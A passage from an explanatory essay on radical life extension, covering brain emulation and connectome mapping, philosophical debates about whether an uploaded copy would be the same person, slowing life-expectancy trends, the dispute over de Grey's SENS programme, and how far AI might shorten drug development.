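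| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111 or 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most experts placed the level of detail needed between the second and fourth rows. The computing power required varies ten-million-fold over that range, so the poll left the amount needed very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the third row is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

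Computing speed may no longer be the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulation with simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which a single leading AI chip can manage. The simulation would also need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip has, so engineers would have to split it across many chips and pass signals between them fast enough.

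### What an emulation would offer

The main attraction is backups, which would protect a person against anything that did not destroy every copy at once. A person who saved a backup every week could still lose up to a week of their life. The model in the second row of the table takes up 8,000 terabytes, which is well within the capacity of a data centre.

An emulation could also run faster than a brain. At a hundred times normal speed, an emulated person would experience 2,200 years in 22 calendar years. They would not need the many repairs that de Grey proposed for the ageing body, because they could move to another machine when one wore out.

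Ordinary research looks too slow to let most people now alive survive as digital minds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. When researchers asked neuroscientists by what year there would be a 50% chance of a human brain emulation, the median answer was about 2125, when someone who is 20 in 2026 would be about 119.

Supporters who hope to benefit themselves therefore tend to count on superintelligence, or on the rapid progress they expect just before it. Kurzweil's prediction of mind backups in the mid-2040s depends on this. Millions of artificial workers would presumably be a great help to a field with 500 workers, especially since AI already does much of the tracing. Better automation helped cut the cost of mapping one neuron from about $16,500, for the first worm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At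 $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $1 billion, researchers would need to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

A superintelligence could design better microscopes for scanning a preserved brain and make better inferences from the images, but it could not recover information that the preservation had destroyed.

### What researchers have mapped so far

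| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain, in a female and a male | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients |

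A fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse's has 500 times as many as the fly's, and a human's has 1,200 times as many as the mouse's. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. The complete connectome of an adult fly's brain followed in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

In September 2026 a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Google announced a second fly connectome, from a male. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* puts it at more than 300 million connections. The two teams almost certainly counted connections differently, since flies of the same species are unlikely to differ that much.

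The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains 523 million synapses and about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the mouse brain. In the human sample, from the temporal cortex, researchers have identified about 16,000 cells and fully checked 104. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes, about 250,000 times the size of the finished model in the second row of the earlier table.

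A bigger map would still leave out most of what researchers need for the fourth step. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong the connections are. Researchers can fill the gap in small animals by recording the living brain, although nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep such recordings out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, then using that knowledge to interpret maps of larger brains, though nobody knows how well it would transfer.

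Work on the worm C. elegans suggests how hard it would be to emulate a human brain. Forty years after the first map of its 302 neurons, models can reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviour, but researchers still don't have a faithful emulation.

### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

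The fly's brain came mainly from a model that Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, and colleagues had published in 2024. They took the wiring from the connectome and estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule: it adds up incoming signals, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Shiu's team also tested the model's predictions by using light to activate particular neurons in living flies. Some held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper.

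Eon Systems connected this model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few output neurons send the body commands such as "turn" or "groom". Eon acknowledged several limits in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The body already had controllers for walking, the company chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and activity in the visual system had little effect on behaviour. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

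The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026) makes the most damaging criticism. The body could already walk and groom, so a short script could have produced much the same video by telling it to groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them.

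Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Since a worm has no legs, the ability to walk must have come from the training. The experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a lifelike brain, though it isn't an exact test of Eon's system, because the company says it chose the links between brain and body by hand. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

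Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would require roughly 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and researchers have so far mapped 0.2% of a mouse's brain. More fly demonstrations followed the release of the male connectome, including one in which a virtual fly played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

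### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain retains

A person who hopes to return as an emulation after death needs their memories to be stored in the brain's structure, because its activity stops at death. There is good evidence that long-term memories can survive such a stop. *Structural brain preservation* notes that in some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes with memory and personality largely intact. This evidence doesn't show which structures hold the memories, or whether anyone could read them with a microscope.

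Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put these questions to 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest came from the lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Their median estimates for an animal's brain after ideal preservation, with chemical fixing followed by deep cooling, were as follows.

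- There was a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories.
- There was a 40% chance that researchers could in theory use it to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory, if they had recordings only from other animals of the species.
- The chance rose to 62% if they had also made detailed recordings of that animal's own brain cells.

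The neuroscientists' estimates of the chance that recovery would work clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the 41% figure does not represent a typical opinion. Those who had published on memory were less hopeful, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied to the invitation. One of the three investigators works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people after death. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it would not have especially attracted enthusiasts for uploading.

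For humans, the 40% figure is probably more relevant than the 62% figure, since nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell. Both figures assume ideal preservation and concern what is possible in theory. The respondents' median dates for an even chance of achieving an emulation in practice were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They put the chance of a human emulation by 2075 at 10%.

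### Whether the copy would be the person

If the technology works, an emulation could remember the person's childhood and recognise their friends. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether it would be the same person, and remarked that even an exact physical copy of a brain might not be the same person.

Chalmers illustrates this problem in his 2010 paper with a scanner that leaves the original unharmed. A man called Dave is scanned, and afterwards there are two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave is surely Dave. DigiDave is a different individual from BioDave, since the two could have a conversation, so he can't be Dave as well. If the scanner instead destroys the original, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, so a destructive scan looks like death followed by the creation of someone similar.

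One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues their mental life, as long as only one such continuer exists. On this view, Dave survives a destructive scan if it leads to one emulation, but not if it leads to two. The view is consistent, but it has the odd result that a technician would end Dave's life by starting a second emulation in another building, without affecting the first.

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with electronics that do exactly the same job. Dave stays awake and notices no difference. It seems wrong to say that he died in any particular month, but after 100 months his whole brain is electronic. If he is still Dave, a person can survive the move to a machine. And if he can survive the change over 100 months, perhaps he can survive it over 100 minutes, and then it is hard to explain why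 an instantaneous change would kill him.

The weakness of this argument is that many small changes can add up to a large one, just as a man can go bald even though losing any single hair doesn't make him bald. Chalmers was not certain which argument was right, but he said he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were a slowly failing body.

For someone deciding whether to be scanned, this position is less helpful than it appears. Gradual replacement is probably much harder than slicing a dead brain, because engineers would have to install billions of working parts inside a living one. Digital minds may also lose their main advantage over repaired bodies, which is that they can be restored from backups. If people survive only when the change is gradual, restoring a backup after an accident creates a new person, and the one who had the accident is still dead.

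### Parfit's answer

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to you, such as your memories, intentions and character, rather than whether that person is you. He imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a new body, where each half carries on his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, we would say that he had survived. When both work, he can't be identical to two different people, so strictly he no longer exists, but he has lost nothing that he would have had with one success. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, because the psychological links can hold to more than one person.

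If Parfit is right, a destructive scan is about as good as ordinary survival, provided the emulation carries on the person's mental life. He held this view partly because he thought ordinary survival was less special than people assume. His view also implies that a scan can preserve more or less of what matters. An emulation that kept nine-tenths of your memories would preserve most of it, and a backup from last week would preserve more than one made twenty years ago.

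Many people can't accept this when they imagine BioDave. Suppose he learns after the scan that he has a week to live. DigiDave will carry on nearly all his memories and plans, so by Parfit's standard BioDave loses little by dying. But BioDave will still be ill for a week, and he won't wake up in the computer when he dies. Parfit thought this reaction came from a false belief in a self that is separate from the brain, the body and their experiences. He may be right, but someone who doesn't believe in such a self can still care whether their own brain survives.

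### The biological view

Eric Olson gives a reason for siding with BioDave in *The Human Animal* (1997). He argues that each of us is a human organism. You were once an embryo with no memories, and you could one day be in a permanent coma with none. The organism is the same throughout, so psychological links can't be what makes you the same individual over time.

A computer program is not an organism, so on the biological view nobody survives a destructive scan, however accurate it is. Replacing damaged parts of the brain with electronics inside a living body might be survivable, as an artificial heart is. But if surgeons then switched off the body and moved the program to a data centre, the organism would die. People who hold this view therefore have reason to put their hopes in the medical treatments instead.

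Brain transplants pose a difficulty for Olson's view. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you went with the brain, although most of the organism stayed behind. Someone convinced by that case might think that a person survives only if their brain does, which would still rule out surviving a procedure that slices the brain.

### Doubts about consciousness

An emulation might also have no experiences. The American philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anybody wet. He thought that consciousness, like digestion, depends on what a biological organ physically does, and that a program only describes this. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reach a similar conclusion from a theory that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. They argue that an ordinary digital computer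 has the wrong structure, even if it runs a perfect model of a human brain. On their theory, an emulation might be conscious if it ran on very different hardware, built with the same connections as the brain.

Defenders of uploading reply that a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, is a real calculation, and that the mind may be more like a calculation. Chalmers supports them with the case of Dave, whose brain is replaced part by part. If Dave's experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly when one small part was replaced or fade gradually. A sudden loss seems arbitrary. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see only a dull trace of red while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a thinking person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that Dave would remain conscious.

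This argument rests on plausibility, and no experiment on Dave could confirm it, because the replacement parts behave exactly as the old ones did and he would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded. For the same reason, an emulation's report that the procedure went well would be weak evidence for the next person considering it.

### When to be scanned

Most people can't be sure which of these views is right. Let q be the chance that the scan works technically, and p the chance that the emulation would be conscious and would count as survival in the sense that you care about. If you have L years left and could expect U years as an emulation, a destructive scan gives more expected years when

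p × q × U > L.

By this test, a healthy 30-year-old who has 50 years left and could expect 1,000 years as an emulation should accept the scan if p × q is above 5%. Few people would trade 50 good years for a 6% chance of 1,000, and healthy people can wait instead. Someone with a month to live would give up only that month by accepting the scan.

So the best time for a destructive scan is usually near the end of life. But someone who waits might die too suddenly to be preserved well, or develop dementia, which destroys the structures the scan is supposed to record. A person who expects dementia might reasonably choose to be scanned earlier, if they think it likely enough that they would survive as the emulation.

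The formula also treats failure as no worse than death, which may be wrong. An emulation would depend entirely on whoever ran the computer, who could pause it, copy it or make it suffer. If the emulation would be somebody else, a dying person who accepts the scan gives up their last month without gaining any more life, and also decides what will happen to another person.

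## The view that ageing will not yield in time

A sceptic can deny that medicine will save people now alive without showing that ageing is incurable. A cure in 2150 would prove de Grey right about the biology but come too late for almost everyone alive today. Sceptics see no sign in death rates of the change that believers expect, and they think the biology gives little reason to expect it within a few decades.

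### Why curing one disease adds so few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that an adult's risk of dying grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In rich countries it doubles about every eight years. If someone's yearly risk is 0.05% at age 30, the risk at age x is

0.05% × 2^((x − 30)/8)

which gives 0.8% at 62 and 6.4% at 86.

Suppose that one disease causes a quarter of deaths at every age, and researchers find a complete cure. Everyone's risk of dying falls by a quarter. But because that risk doubles about every eight years, it returns to its old level after 8 × log₂(4/3) years, or about 3.3, so people typically die about 3.3 years later than they would have. A 78-year-old saved from a heart attack still has a 78-year-old's risk of cancer, stroke and pneumonia, and that risk doubles by 86.

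| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to a typical life |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

*Knee-Jerk Reactions* (2005), a post on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, quotes a *Der Spiegel* article that gives a similar figure. Eliminating cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes would in theory let people live only 14 years longer. In the simple model, a gain of 14 years means preventing about 70% of deaths. The true gain could be smaller, because people saved from heart disease are probably frailer than average and may soon die of something else.

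For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years a decade, but that pace gets harder to keep up once there are few children's lives left to save. It then requires cutting adults' risk of death by about 23% every decade. Longevity escape velocity, at which each person's risk of death stops rising with age, would require a cut of about 58% a decade.

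### The slowing of life expectancy

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would have to slow, even if medicine advanced faster. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the average would pass 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of the prediction in *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019. They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), plus Hong Kong and the United States, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

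Gains slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong, where Olshansky suspects that the large increases came later. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. The American figures are 3.1% and 1.3%. Across all the places studied, the averages are 5.1% and 1.8%, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io. InsideHook's *Have We Reached Peak Human Life Expectancy?* quotes Olshansky and colleagues as saying that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men.

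They also calculated how long people would have to live for life expectancy to keep rising at the old pace. About one in five Japanese women would live past 120, and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky said the team hoped readers would find this ridiculous. The calculation shows that nobody should extend the old trend without a reason. But people who expect a treatment for ageing already expect lives of that length, so these figures won't persuade them.

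The longest lives haven't lengthened much either. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, points out in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that average life expectancy rose over the period while maximum lifespan did not. The record still belongs to Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

A life expectancy figure for 2019 usually means the average lifespan if 2019's death rates never changed. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead forecasts how long people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live, using data from 23 rich countries and six forecasting methods. In the leading country for each birth year, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. If that had continued, people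 born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts give gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no group born by 2000 reaches an average of 100.

To check whether their methods underestimated life expectancy, the researchers used them to forecast it for people born from 1919 to 1938, for whom they had nearly complete records. Some methods gave forecasts that were too low. But for the leading countries, the errors were 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, so they can't explain all of the slowdown.

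More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five. Their death rates are now so low that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy, and no later discovery can change how many people born by 2000 died in childhood. Andrade and colleagues also tested a forecast that doubled the future pace of improvement at every age. In Switzerland, this raised the forecast gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52.

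### Whether past trends can test a treatment for ageing

Some of the slowdown has political and economic causes rather than biological ones. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* (2025) dates the slowdown in many rich countries to around 2012 and links it to austerity and widening inequality. Governments could reverse these trends without a medical breakthrough, but even a return to the old pace would be far from escape velocity.

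*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, is more hopeful. It points out that life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions, including parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many people thought the gains were over because medicine had already beaten most infectious diseases. Then death rates from heart disease fell sharply. People have also passed several upper limits that researchers had proposed for human life. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but all of those surprises together produced the trend of about three years a decade, which is far short of escape velocity.

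The believers' main reply is that twentieth-century medicine did not treat ageing, so its record can't show what such a treatment would do. In the Gompertz model, with the risks given above, half of all 30-year-olds live past about 85. If a treatment made the risk of death double every 16 years from age 30, instead of every eight, half would live past about 125. Curing the causes of a quarter of all deaths would raise the original figure of 85 by only about three years.

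Both teams of demographers allow for this. Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself, and Andrade and colleagues say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that, over several decades, an industry that treats the causes of ageing should do much better than one that treats the symptoms.

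That seems likely if researchers find treatments that work. But the same post concedes that no such therapy is widely used in clinics and that nobody knows how effective the first ones will be. The reply therefore shows only that the demographic evidence can't rule out success. Believers still need evidence from biology that a treatment can slow or reverse ageing in people, and that it will arrive soon enough.

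### What the biology suggests

For much of the twentieth century, biologists looked for a single cause of ageing, such as damage from reactive forms of oxygen or the shortening of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Most now think it has several interconnected causes, as *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) explains. *Open problems in ageing science*, a research roadmap from November 2025, lists basic questions that remain unanswered, including "Why do we age?" and whether fundamental ageing processes exist.

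De Grey's approach partly avoids this problem, since doctors could remove damage without knowing exactly how it arose. But interactions between the causes make repair harder too. *The machine-like repair of aging*, a philosophical critique, questions his assumption that an organism is a sophisticated machine. A mechanic can switch off a car and replace its parts one at a time, but a body has to keep running during repair. Its parts also constantly signal to and rebuild one another, so a treatment that helps one tissue may harm another. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a cancer biologist, raises this worry about several proposed treatments, including cellular reprogramming.

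Animal results have also been a poor guide to people. Scientists nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm by silencing a single gene, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), an essay in favour of longer lives. Researchers have known since the 1930s that a low-calorie diet can lengthen the lives of mice and rats by up to half. De Grey himself, in BBVA OpenMind's *Why Is Aging Still Resisting Medical Intervention?*, counts this discovery among the field's "false dawns". The effect is even larger in worms, because a worm starved at a certain stage switches to a path of development that people don't have.

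No treatment has been shown to lengthen human life by anything like these proportions. In the early 2000s, scientists who study ageing warned in a position statement, quoted in Scientific American, that no product on sale had been proved to slow ageing. Even Fight Aging!'s *What is aging?* says that, for a basically healthy person, no available technology works nearly as well as exercise and eating less.

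Proof in people would take decades, but animal research has advanced. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists clearing senescent cells and partial reprogramming among the methods that have lengthened animals' lives. These results make some of the proposed treatments more credible than they were twenty years ago, but they don't show how much a person would gain.

### The dispute over de Grey's programme

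De Grey calls his seven repairs Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. In a July 2005 article in *EMBO Reports*, "Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress and costing lives", he complained that his colleagues were avoiding the debate.

To provoke a debate, the magazine *Technology Review* had by then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could convince independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* reprints the offer. De Grey's own Methuselah Foundation put up half the money.

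In November, before the referees had reached a decision, 28 gerontologists, including Olshansky, published a joint statement in *EMBO Reports*, *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They pointed out that none of the proposed repairs had ever been shown to extend the life of any organism. In a passage quoted by senescence.info, a reference site on ageing, they called the programme "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists.

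Warner and colleagues also argued that the overall chance of success was the product of the small chances for each part. About 20% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, according to senescence.info. If each of the seven repairs had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of all seven working would be about one in 78,000.

This overstates the difficulty, because researchers can try more than one drug for each repair. With ten independent attempts at each, the chance of at least one success per repair is about 89%, and the chance of succeeding at all seven is about 45%. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. If ten drugs aim to remove the same waste from cells, and that waste contributes little to ageing, all ten will fail to slow it.

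In July 2006 the challenge's five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, announced that nobody had won. Live Science reported that five teams had entered and three had met the terms. Myhrvold wrote that SENS was a set of mostly untested hypotheses in a "middle ground" that some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt. Venter thought that critics of SENS hadn't shown it to be unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters hadn't made a compelling case for it either. *Technology Review* still gave $10,000 to a team led by the biologist Preston Estep for the best entry. The Methuselah Foundation objected that the critics had lost and should get nothing.

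Estep's team was also dissatisfied. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) objected that none of the judges was an expert on ageing, and called SENS pseudoscience that misrepresented the evidence. The most specific disagreement was about whether de Grey's list of damage is complete. De Grey includes mutations in the cell nucleus only because they cause cancer, but Estep argued that these mutations, together with changes in the chemical marks that control genes, may contribute to ageing in other ways.

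In one of the disputed studies, some X-chromosome genes that mouse cells normally keep switched off came back on as the mice aged. De Grey wrote that the data suggested this change was slowing at later ages. Estep replied that it levelled off only in a group of mutant mice, and that in normal mice it kept increasing at every age measured, in both tissues studied. If such changes harm people, de Grey's seven repairs would leave them untreated, and they could eventually kill a patient who had received all seven.

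The verdict is little evidence of whether SENS would work. Under the terms, critics had to prove that the programme did not deserve discussion, and a plan can deserve discussion and still fail. De Grey later claimed, in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), that SENS could be feasible within decades and lead to "four-digit lifespans of many people alive today". Neither the judges' verdict nor the animal experiments of the time supported such a strong claim.

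### Whether the hope is a religion

Other critics focus more on the believers than on the biology. Jason Pontin, the editor who ran the challenge, said that de Grey was doing religion more than science, according to Fight Aging!'s *Cynthia Kenyon Backs Out* (2005). Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Others call it "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven, some without ever dying.

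In both stories, a great change is coming, death is overcome, and some people now alive will be there to benefit. But Kurzweil and de Grey rely on physical treatments and have given dates, so others can check whether they were right.

A more testable version of the charge, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, is that forecasters place the breakthrough just inside their own expected lifetimes. Kurzweil would be in his early eighties at the dates he gives for escape velocity. De Grey gave it an even chance by 2036, when he would be 73. But two well-known cases don't establish a pattern, and people who expect a breakthrough in time to save them have more reason than others to promote that forecast and become known for it.

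Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim in 2012 on 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign that the dates clustered near the end of the forecasters' lives. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to seem relevant but far enough off that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. The test covered only AI, though, and forecasters may be more tempted to pick a convenient date when the subject is their own death.

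Yudkowsky replied to Horgan that "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whatever the truth is, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence that they are wrong. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet. The way to find out is to open the closet and look, even though people may reject the idea because it seems childish.

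He was defending the intelligence explosion, but the argument applies equally to ageing. Whether a drug removes damage from cells doesn't depend on why anyone wants it to. The argument also applies to de Grey's critics. De Grey wrote that some colleagues saw SENS as a threat to the respectability of their field, which may be true, but it doesn't answer their objections.

Motives still matter when people rely on a forecaster's judgement, as most of us must. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of escape velocity by 2040, and someone who badly wants it predicts it. If he would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, Bayes's rule raises your estimate only to 11%. If he would make it only 20% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 33%. Wishful thinking removes most of the support a forecast would otherwise give, but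 it does not justify lowering your estimate below 10%.

Yudkowsky answered Horgan's separate complaint about distraction by arguing that unaligned AI could kill everyone, but that doesn't justify spending money on longer life. De Grey argued, more relevantly, that postponing ageing would do far more for public health than its share of research funding suggests. The Gompertz arithmetic supports him, and Olshansky also wants more research on ageing, though he hopes for healthier years rather than much longer lives.

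The closest thing to a direct test for ageing is de Grey's proposal to triple the time that older mice have left to live, which nobody has reported achieving. Success would be the best evidence so far that repair can work, and repeated failure by well-funded teams would be far stronger evidence against his programme than anything about his motives.

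## Whether faster research could shorten the path to treatments

Amodei and the drug developers who rejected his timetable disagree mainly about how much of medical research is thinking, which AI could speed up, and how much is waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. Records of how long drugs take to develop, and at what stage they fail, give a partial answer.

### Where the years go

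| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that succeed | What better reasoning could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target, usually a protein, and design a molecule that acts on it | 2.5 to 4 years | About 50% | Most of it |
| Animal and cell tests | They check that the molecule is safe enough to try in people | About 1 year | About 70% | Some, if fewer tests are needed |
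| Phase I | A few dozen people, often healthy, take it to test safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and analysis |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it, giving the first good evidence of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | Planning and the choice of patients, but not follow-up |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3.3 years | 58% | Planning and recruitment, but not follow-up |
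| Review | Regulators study the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% | Most of the paperwork |

A drug that gets through every stage takes about 15 years, and only about one in 13 drugs that enter phase I reaches the market. The figures in the last four rows come from an analysis by BIO, an American trade group, of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the other success rates and the figure of one year for animal tests. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by scientists at the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, gives the discovery time, which is an industry average.

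Suppose a programme takes 12 years, 40% of which is spent thinking. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the programme would take 7.2 years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did the thinking ten times as fast as people, the programme would take 7.7 years, less than six months longer than if the thinking were instant.

Better reasoning could matter more by preventing failures. Suppose companies start 12 programmes at once, each with an independent 8% chance of success, and start another 12 whenever a whole round fails. Each round has a 63% chance of producing at least one success, so the first success takes 1.6 rounds on average, or 19 years if a round takes 12 years. Shortening each round to 7.2 years cuts the average wait to 11.4 years. If AI also chose better targets and molecules, raising each programme's chance of success to 24%, at least one programme in a round would succeed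 96% of the time, and the average wait would fall to about 7.5 years.

This difference matters for de Grey's plan, in which the first treatments give patients about 20 more years. If successes come 19 years apart, the second treatment arrives barely in time, but if they come 7.5 years apart, patients get two more treatments before those 20 years run out.

Some evidence suggests that better use of existing data can prevent failures. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Even without better ideas, companies can also raise their chance of at least one success by running more trials in parallel. If 36 programmes each had an 8% chance of success and their failures were independent, that chance would be 95%.

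The COVID-19 vaccines show how much faster trials can be. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, after years of research on related viruses. American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Designing it faster would have saved almost none of those 11 months. But the testing took far less than the usual ten years, because the company overlapped the stages and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Infection was also so common that a trial of 30,000 people could show a clear difference within months. Money and urgency could speed up trials of treatments for ageing too, but those trials would need longer to show a difference because ageing harms people more slowly than a virus does.

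### How drugs found with AI have done

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the drug that best shows AI's effect on the timetable. The disease causes scar tissue to build up in the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. *AI Meets IPF* reports that Insilico's programmes took an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate. Companies report such figures about themselves, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about them.

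The later stages have taken much longer. Insilico began testing the drug in people about two and a half years after the project started, and phase I was under way by early 2022. The first phase III patient received a dose in September 2026. Zuojun Xu, who leads that trial, expects three to four years from the start of phase III to approval "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project began. Trials and approval would account for about eight of those years, which finding the drug faster would not have shortened.

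*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase IIa trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The trial mainly tested safety. In the drug groups, between 72% and 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% in the placebo group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

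The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. The 119 ml difference is encouraging, but the groups were small. Combining the two published margins of error gives a rough 95% range for the drug's effect, from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of 248 ml. On that calculation, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* goes too far in calling the improvement over placebo statistically significant.

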